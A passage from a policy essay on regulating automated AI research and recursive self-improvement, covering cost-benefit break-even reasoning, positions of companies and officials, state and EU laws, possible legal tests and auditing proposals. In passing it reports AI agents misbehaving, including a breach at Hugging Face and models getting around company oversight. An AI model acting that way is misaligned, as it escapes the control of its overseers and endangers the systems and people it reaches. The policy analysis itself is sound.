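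Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to determine whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's fixes address the cause. Without knowing the cause, a developer may train away the behaviour it tests for but leave the underlying flaw in place.

All this evidence comes from companies where people still choose what to investigate and what to change. Automated safety research might find flaws faster than people can, and agents have already done well on one safety research problem where results could be scored reliably. But nobody has observed several generations of models built mostly by AI, so there is no direct evidence of whether flaws would grow or shrink from one generation to the next.

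Correction also takes time, and a new model can be ready before outside investigators have explained what went wrong with an earlier one. METR's first agreement with Anthropic to investigate the breaches runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. When Anthropic published its own assessment in September, before METR had finished, it already had two newer models to test, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

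## The case for default rules and the case for low priority

Rules for AI research differ enormously in cost, so the same estimate of the danger can justify one rule and count against another. Suppose self-improvement will cause a loss of size L with probability p, and a rule that costs C would prevent a share e of that loss. On average, the rule saves p · e · L. It is worth having if this saving exceeds C, which happens when p is above the break-even probability:

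p* = C / (e · L)

Suppose the loss, L, is $10 trillion, a little less than a tenth of annual world output. A duty to report on automated research might cost $50 million and prevent 1% of the loss, or $100 billion. It pays for itself if p, the probability of the loss, is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A slowdown of AI research might cost $500 billion in delayed products and medicines and prevent 10% of the loss, or $1 trillion. It pays for itself only if p is above 50%.

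These figures are invented, but they are so far apart that rough estimates of p are good enough. The probability given earlier for an intelligence explosion beginning by the end of 2028 was 2.5% to 37.5%. The chance of a $10 trillion loss must be lower, because an explosion might do little harm. If an explosion had a one-in-three chance of causing such a loss, p would be between about 0.8% and 12.5%. Across that whole range, the reporting duty would be worth its cost but the slowdown would not. Whether the risk is high enough to regulate therefore depends on the rule being considered.

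A report helps only if it leads someone to act differently, but that change can be worth far more than the report costs. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that p is 5% and a 20% chance that p is 80%. On average p is 20%, so the $500 billion slowdown would save only $200 billion and looks like a mistake. If reports showed which case was true, the government could slow research only in the dangerous one, where the slowdown saves $800 billion. A 20% chance of gaining $300 billion is worth $60 billion. Even if the reports had only a 1% chance of showing which case was true, they would be worth $600 million, twelve times their cost.

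### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody has measured e for any of these rules, and a different guess about e or L can reverse the answer.

| Rule | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Size of loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $50 million | 1% | $10 trillion | 0.05% |
| Reporting duty that officials mostly ignore | $50 million | 0.01% | $10 trillion | 5% |
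| Slowdown | $500 billion | 10% | $10 trillion | 50% |
| Slowdown that companies mostly evade | $500 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | 500%, so it never pays |
| Slowdown, with a far larger loss at stake | $500 billion | 10% | $1,000 trillion | 0.5% |

A rule can also make the loss more likely, in which case e is negative and the rule is not worth adopting even if it costs nothing. For example, a rule that slows careful companies more than careless ones could leave the careless ones with the best models.

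Extinction poses a different problem because nobody agrees on a price for the human species. If L is infinite, the break-even probability is zero for every rule that helps at all. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, accept this reasoning in theory but find it a poor guide to AI policy. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the overall risk, because research would continue in authoritarian states. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could lead to an infinite loss too. The choice then depends on whether a rule makes catastrophe more or less likely overall, rather than on monetary costs.

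Many people also refuse on principle to let tiny probabilities of vast losses dictate what they do, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger promises to repay his victim with a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing over the wallet. This is a good objection to anyone who admits that the chance of disaster is one in a billion and relies on the size of L. It doesn't apply to a danger with a probability of a few percent, which is higher than the yearly chance of the house fires people insure against.

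Winter and Bullock come closer to the mugger's reasoning when they defend spending on preparation. They argue that even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. This argument would support almost any spending with a conceivable benefit, but they apply it only to policies that hardly slow innovation, where the worst likely outcome is wasted public money.

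### Who wants which rules, and why

The Future of Life Institute takes the position closest to strict default regulation. Its policy director, Brakel, wants countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe (*We must pressure AI companies*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, told the Associated Press that building fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" (Fortune, *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026).

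The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by employees of AI companies, calls on the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone could sign it and still oppose slowing down today. Fist and Khan, of the US think tank the Institute for Progress, think the letter implies that companies are close to fully automating AI development, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They want the government to take cheap precautions now and slow research only if serious risks emerge.

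Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development now, and gave two reasons in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. By "pacing", Amodei means giving companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement,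 but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Others oppose strict rules even though they take an intelligence explosion seriously. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball sees a real possibility that superintelligence will follow serious automation within months or a couple of years. He still opposes government safety standards for now because he doubts that officials could design good ones. Winter and Bullock also object to heavy rules because bad ones do harm.

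The most powerful opponents likewise talk mainly about the drawbacks of regulation. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, although he also signed a voluntary safety accord with technology executives. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, said in a podcast interview in January 2026 that talk of doom discourages investment that would make AI safer.

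Narayanan and Kapoor are unusual in relying heavily on probability. They expect AI to change society gradually, and also think restricting access to powerful AI would itself cause harm.

But arguments about cost often depend on an unstated judgement about probability. Winter and Bullock observe that support for leaving AI to the market tends to depend on doubts about how capable AI will become, and that hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If an opponent of all rules would stop objecting once they were sure that an intelligence explosion would begin next year, their disagreement is about the evidence.

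### Slow laws and wrong targets

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a law that took two years to pass would take effect after twenty years of progress at today's pace. This is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance.

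But legislators who act early have to guess what they will be regulating. Winter and Bullock's example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete. The government's hands-off approach to the early internet has worked better. In 2024 the California legislature passed an AI safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model that the bill would not have covered, from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

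Ball expects standards written now to make safety practices worse. Better AI will also change which standards are possible and desirable, so he prefers to wait. But that reason for waiting will still apply for as long as AI keeps improving. He does want private organisations, with government oversight, to start checking now whether AI companies do what they claim, and he compares the companies' safety policies to accounts that nobody audits.

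A company can handle the same uncertainty by publishing a rough policy and revising it often. Karnofsky (2024) recommends this in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* because research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. He points to "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. But laws are much harder to revise than company policies. A legislature can partly solve this by letting an agency update the definitions, though this gives unelected officials more power over an important technology.

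The danger that regulators will choose the wrong target is a strong argument against rules that dictate how companies do research. It is a weaker argument against reporting requirements, because a regulator that asks for the wrong figure wastes only some staff time and can ask for a different one next year.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's strategy is an attempt to avoid both mistakes. They want governments to hold back from heavy regulation for now, but to acquire the information, expertise and legal powers to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They call this "radical optionality", and it rests on four assumptions:

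1. AI could bring a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody can say with much confidence what such AI will be able to do, or what its risks and benefits will be.
3. Governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such military importance to some degree.
4. Building the capacity to do this well takes years.

Winter and Bullock's strategy is radical mainly because it would have governments spend almost any amount of money and political capital on preparation that seems likely to help. Companies would report sensitive information to a government office and publish the rest. Employees could warn officials about serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if no one had broken a law. Audits would begin once the reporting worked.

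If AI progress levels off, most of this preparation will have been unnecessary and taxpayers will have lost some money. If a crisis comes, officials will already know the companies and the technology. Fist and Khan worry that if the government is unprepared, politicians under public pressure might pass draconian laws, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow risky research and useful applications alike. Caleb Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* supports the approach for a similar reason, recommending policies that work well whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

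Clark agrees with the recommendations but is less sure that the powers will stay mild. Winter and Bullock think their proposals give governments little they could abuse. Clark replies that a sufficiently motivated government can often make a power much more forceful than its drafters imagined. His agreement is not entirely independent, since he and Winter both co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper.

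A government could also collect the right information and not act on it. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alert about the company's agents and let the test continue. A regulator could make the same mistake, especially if acting meant confronting the country's most valuable companies. This is the main argument for a trigger rule, because officials would need a reason not to act.

People who want much stricter rules may find optionality inadequate. Winter and Bullock advise them to support it anyway, because a moratorium has no realistic chance of becoming law soon and better information would help any later campaign. That is good advice unless modest measures reduce the pressure for stronger ones, and nobody has good evidence on whether they do.

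### Irreversible harm and delayed benefits

Nobody can reverse an extinction or reliably recall an AI system that has escaped, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad rule. For this reason, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, compares self-improvement to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more transmissible or deadlier to study it.

The comparison with gain-of-function research is apt in one important respect, because in both cases the danger begins in the laboratory, before anyone releases a product. It is a weaker case for a broad ban. Medicine can do without most gain-of-function experiments, whereas AI companies increasingly use AI for nearly all their research. The US government also struggled to define which virus experiments to restrict. In 2014 it stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, then exempted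 some of them, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Distinguishing dangerous self-improvement from a model fixing a slow piece of training code would be even harder. The comparison therefore supports outside review of specific kinds of experiment, if someone can define them, more than a ban on all automated research.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Winter and Bullock add the example of nuclear power, where excessive regulation has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. Governments could have repealed those rules but mostly did not, so the possibility of repeal offers limited reassurance.

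Both kinds of loss can at least be measured in lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a slowdown that delayed this by a year would lead to 60 million deaths. Reducing the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number on average, out of the 8 billion people alive today. If AI could prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough to offset the delay. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

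This calculation favours a slowdown only if the extra time makes AI safer. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too limited to deceive anyone or act by themselves. He compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible after the incidents of 2026, but he is predicting the value of work that his own company would do.

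Fist and Khan argue that limiting automated research need not slow innovation overall. Companies could move people and chips to other uses, such as scientific tools like AlphaFold (a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins), or defences against cyberattacks and disease. This would make up for some of the lost innovation, but probably not all of it. Companies presumably put their chips into AI research because they expect it to be most profitable, so a government would have to offer them a reason to use the chips elsewhere.

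### Companies that race and companies that write the rules

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to rivals that don't, which is the usual explanation for why voluntary caution will fail. Anthropic has lost safety-minded researchers over this competitive pressure. One of them, Jacob Coxon, warned when he resigned in September that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Singh.

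Yet both leading companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its latest models after its agents misbehaved again, the Associated Press reported. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer. In November it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

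These pauses show that companies can slow down despite competition, but the pauses were short. OpenAI's pauses mostly followed serious incidents, although Anthropic says that no incident prompted its November delay. Each company also decided for itself when to resume. Google, meanwhile, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

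Anthropic's newest restriction is a better indication of what a company will do without a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer is almost worthless. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would lead to dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, and six waits of 90 days about a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Häggström compares slowing down to driving more gently through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks companies need to stop.

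Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take an interest in the practices. He admits that this works best for a leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks that competition to match them doesn't justify speeding up the field.

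Critics of regulation also start from company self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Amodei's supporters that regulation would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. Huang has said that AI executives who ask for regulation have a conflict of interest. He has a financial interest too, since slower AI development could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

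Even Ball's private verification could benefit established companies. He warns that its cost might keep new companies out, and that the verifiers might become lenient towards the companies that pay them or lobby with them for rules that discourage new rivals. The cost could be low. Ball estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, although a start-up with little revenue would pay a much larger share. Ball also has a declared interest, a small stake in a company that insures AI.

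How much incumbents can gain from a rule depends on what it allows them to control. A licence to do frontier research would be very valuable to the companies that already had one. But a duty to report on automated research, if limited to the most capable developers, would give them paperwork that smaller rivals do not have. Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, warns governments against giving companies another advantage, protection from lawsuits, in return for accepting inspections.

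### China and agreed limits

Almost every American argument against slowing down refers to China. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. If a 90-day wait after each new model stopped research completely, four models would use up a twelve-month lead. Since research would continue with older models, the actual loss would be smaller, but a strict enough US rule could still let China take the lead.

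If the fear is that a hostile government will use AI to dominate its rivals, it matters a great deal which country develops it first. But being first is no advantage if nobody will be able to control the system. A US official who considers loss of control the main danger should therefore want both the US and China to slow down, and has little reason to hurry just because China might.

Amodei wants to slow AI development while staying ahead of China. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models better against theft. He also wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China. Chip restrictions could preserve enough of a lead to allow a slowdown, but they could also make China less willing to agree to one. A reader of Fist and Khan's article noticed a similar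 conflict in their plan, which includes extending the US lead. Doing that through faster research inside US companies would defeat the plan's purpose, but export controls and better security could extend the lead without speeding up research.

Any agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily, but from outside they cannot tell whether its chips are being used to design a better AI or to serve customers. Brakel wants governments to invest in verification built into the hardware, and Chan and colleagues also recommend preparing tools to check compliance. Until such tools exist, each government must choose between trusting its rival and racing it, so this research is worth funding even if no agreement is expected soon.

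The China argument therefore counts heavily against a strict slowdown by one country. It is nearly irrelevant to reporting and audits if the regulator can keep what it learns from leaking abroad, because these measures barely affect the pace of research.

### Attention to present harms and the cost of monitoring

Legislators have limited time, so spending a month on AI self-improvement leaves them a month less for fraud, job losses or faulty AI in hospitals. This lost time is easy to leave out of C because it doesn't appear in any budget. It could be the largest part of C for a complicated law, particularly if the legislature passes only one important AI bill in a session.

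Monitoring needs much less of that time. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, according to Winter and Bullock, would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The emails are probably the cheapest part of monitoring, though. METR needed eleven weeks to assess a single company, and a regulator would need people who can do similar work. Even so, $50 million a year would allow $10 million for each of five companies.

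Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They prefer it to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, which they consider hard to enforce. They also fear that nonproliferation would make society depend on a handful of companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. To build resilience, governments would fund better defences against cyberattacks and disease, collect reports of AI failures, protect whistleblowers and support research that reduces uncertainty about the risks.

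Much of this would be useful even if AI never improved itself. Hospitals with secure computers are also safer from human criminals, and countries that can make vaccines quickly will benefit in the next natural pandemic. The case for resilience therefore does not depend on an intelligence explosion reaching some break-even probability. Fist and Khan include resilience among their own goals, and its provisions on incident reports and whistleblowers overlap with radical optionality, so people with very different forecasts could vote for the same measures.

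Resilience works best when society has time to learn from a harm and the harm is small enough to survive. Both conditions could fail in an intelligence explosion, when threats may arrive faster than defences. Stronger defences outside AI companies would also not stop a flawed model inside a company from passing its flaws to its successor. Someone would have to monitor the research itself to catch that in time.

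## What existing rules cover and what has been proposed

Some default regulation of automated AI research already exists. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to assess and report on the risks of models they use in-house, and the European Union's AI Act probably covers models used in-house too. These duties apply before anyone has shown harm. But they are light, and a company can fulfil them without telling a regulator how much of its research is done by AI or how quickly its models are improving.

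### What the laws require

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main rules that legislators passed or proposed in 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat internal use almost identically. Both define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a company has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. Separate provisions require a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it assesses the risk of a catastrophe from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house and send the state a confidential summary of them every three months.

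Neither law defines extensive use. A company might use a model to run a few experiments at first and to write most of its training code six months later, with no particular day on which the use became extensive.

The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains a little and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to disclose.

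The European rules cover internal use less directly. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including for its own use. The Act's duties for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, but a recital treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A research agent with access to tools and code would be such a system. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that speeding up the development of commercial models should not qualify. Their reading is plausible but untested, and it covers only systems that a company uses in the EU.

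Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. They must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a developer makes a system available to others, and officials could not ask for material on a system they don't know about.

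SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | Does it reach internal use? | What the developer reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Risk summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
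| New York RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term, if the model has some link to the state | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; registration every two years | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if the company uses the system in the EU | Safety procedures and serious incidents; a detailed model report only at market launch | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
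| AIREA | On paper, but with no means of enforcement | Code, data and weights on request | Bill |

All these rules depend on what the company knows about itself. OpenAI took about ten weeks to understand what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face breach, and a 15-day or 72-hour deadline doesn't help with an incident the company hasn't noticed. The state laws also require summaries rather than the underlying data, and neither gives officials an independent way to check them. California protects employees who report dangers only if their job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents.

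Chan and colleagues add that the current reporting rules either cover automated research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore state in a quarterly summary that the risk from internal use is low without disclosing what share of its research AI does, how much compute the AI uses or how much it speeds up the work.

The burden of proof is still mostly on governments. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to show that its automated research is safe enough to continue, and the European code lets each company choose its own criteria for acceptable risk.

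### Federal policy and bills in Congress

The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments. Its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In September 2026 the president and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that such promises can gain some legal weight, even for companies that did not sign, because over time they shape what people regard as reasonable conduct.

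Officials and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of its board should have met to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". That aim addresses break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. None of these milestones concerns how much research AI does or how fast models improve.

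According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, which told AI companies in October to report incidents. This adds federal pressure on AI companies, but officials can learn little from incident reports about research that is going smoothly and very fast.

On the day of the accord, Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14434, directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter point out that it places no duties on companies. The order gives the president's science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition of the new term, but only Congress can change the statutory definition. For now the two terms mean the same thing, so a federal document about "super intelligence" may concern a simple AI system, such as a spam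 filter.

Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Representative Ro Khanna announced a Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*), which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, have introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*).

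*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which makes hearings on such bills more likely. But bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Overriding a presidential veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### What companies have promised

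Companies wrote rules about self-improvement before governments did. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as having safety policies that cover risks from autonomous AI improvement. The policies differ in the danger they describe. Google DeepMind's policy treats the danger as misuse, in which someone uses a model that accelerates AI progress to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework (2023) was closer to I. J. Good's argument. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the framework warned of a system that improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself, in a burst that could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

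OpenAI may already have applied its framework. The Random Archivist's post *2027* reports that OpenAI rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" for self-improvement in November. The post is on a personal blog, so the claim needs checking against OpenAI's own documentation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company may already have crossed. This threshold is unusually close to what people fear because it concerns the speed of progress rather than a test score.

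But a threshold has little effect if the consequences of crossing it are weak. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and dropped this pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition is strongest when no company has a significant lead, so the new policy removes the promise when the company would be most tempted to hurry. Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model in November.

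### Telling a loop from ordinary tool use

Any rule that restricts self-improvement has to distinguish it from everyday programming. An engineer who asks Claude to repair a slow training program is using AI to improve AI. According to The Random Archivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", and explained that its researchers and models were working together on the next models. A prosecutor could quote his remark as an admission under a law that banned recursive self-improvement without defining it.

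One possible test is whether people are involved. According to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna wants to ban AI that "can train itself" without human trainers, which he says nobody can build yet. *Iron Makes Iron* similarly supports laws against AI that controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, but not against the "weak recursion" of a technology that helps in its own production. This test would exempt today's research, but a company could easily evade it by keeping one person in the process to approve everything.

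In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, declared that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues reply that approval means nothing if the person giving it does not understand the work. They point to Anthropic's definition of research that Claude "leads", which has a person supervise, correct and approve the work but does not require that person to understand the result.

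A second test is how much computation was used to train the model. Sanders and Casar's pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A regulator can check this number fairly easily, but it has little to do with self-improvement. During the pause, no company could train or modify a model above the limit, even if people wrote all the code. Better software would also let companies build equally capable models below the limit. If software efficiency grew sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take a sixth of that next year. The new department could adjust the limit annually, but if progress became ten times as fast, the limit would be too high by a factor of almost 90 after three months.

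A test based on speed, like Anthropic's, tracks the danger more closely. However, it requires working out how much of the speed comes from AI, and METR's estimates for Anthropic show how uncertain the answer can be. The test also measures the past few months, when the new models will already have been in use.

Legislators could instead base rules on what an AI system has permission to do. Kwon and Casper note that companies can give internal systems permissions that customers' chatbots don't have, such as starting training runs and writing to experimental code. A law could require a named person to sign off before an AI system starts a large training run, changes its successor's training data or approves its own code. Inspectors could check the company's access records. But harmless work needs some of the same permissions, and a company could get around the law by dividing a restricted job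 among several agents that each have only part of the access.

The table applies these tests, and one based on understanding, to three invented cases.

| Test | A model repairs slow training code and an engineer checks it | Agents try out training methods overnight and a manager approves the winner unread | An AI system plans and starts its successor's training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people involved | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |
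| Training compute above a limit | Depends on the model's size | Depends on the model's size | Depends on the model's size |
| AI has greatly sped up progress | Depends on the company's pace | Depends on the company's pace | Depends on the company's pace |
| AI can change training code | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Nobody responsible understands the work | Allowed | Restricted | Restricted |

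The middle case will probably matter most in the next few years. It is also the hardest, because only the test of understanding distinguishes it from an engineer's routine repair, and that test takes the most work to apply.

Vague wording is a bigger problem when a law carries criminal penalties. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Standard reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity, and would also restrict systems that could help create it. Those systems might include any good coding assistant. In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors also promise an immediate halt to the capacity of AI to develop new AI "instead of humans", but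 that phrase doesn't specify how much human work is enough. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

Making the definition more precise has its own drawback. One researcher told Field and colleagues, in an interview quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A company can stay below a limit on one benchmark while its models improve at everything else. This is a serious objection to a ban that depends on a single number. It matters less if crossing any of several rough limits only triggers an inspection, because the inspector can then consider all the evidence.

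Policy researchers are still working on such limits. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has an $875,000 grant for a project on self-improvement, and says there are no agreed signals for when closer monitoring should begin. According to its description, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the project will produce risk thresholds and a procedure for escalating the response when a system crosses them. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks which configurations of a system call for stronger safeguards, which is close to the test based on permissions. Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose a taxonomy of the activities that matter for self-improvement, and policy options meant to work whether AI develops quickly or slowly. Such a taxonomy suits rules that tighten gradually better than it suits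 a ban, because a ban needs a single cutoff.

### Standard reports and outside auditors

The lightest proposal is to make companies report the same figures in the same way. Chan and colleagues want governments and auditors to receive three kinds of information:

1. Figures that show how likely an intelligence explosion is, such as how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.
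2. Signs that one has begun, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.
3. Details of oversight, including how the company decides to give AI a larger role, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, and what has gone wrong.

The first group would supply numbers that the economic models lack. Chan and colleagues would apply the strongest requirements to companies whose AI is the most capable at AI research or exceeds a set level of that capability.

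Standard definitions matter because without them a company can choose the figure that flatters it. On one scale of automation, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. Both figures are true, but they would give a legislator very different impressions of how automated the research is.

The main weakness of reporting is that nobody has agreed what should happen when a figure rises. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish many such figures, but neither company has proposed a value that would trigger limits. Companies could also report inaccurate figures, by mistake or on purpose, and officials would need outside help to detect them.

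Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work permanently inside some companies. They cite as examples the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and the federal office that supervises national banks.

Proposals differ on who the auditors would answer to. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditors. Khanna wants auditors in every leading AI company who report directly to a new federal agency, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. This would lessen Ball's worry that verifiers go easy on the companies that pay them.

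How closely auditors look is just as important. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that these audits check whether management processes exist, not what staff understand. They also describe a more thorough scheme by Brundage and colleagues (2026) with four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how the work is really done.

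Months may be too long if research accelerates, which is a good argument for keeping auditors inside the company to follow the work as it happens.

### Comprehension audits

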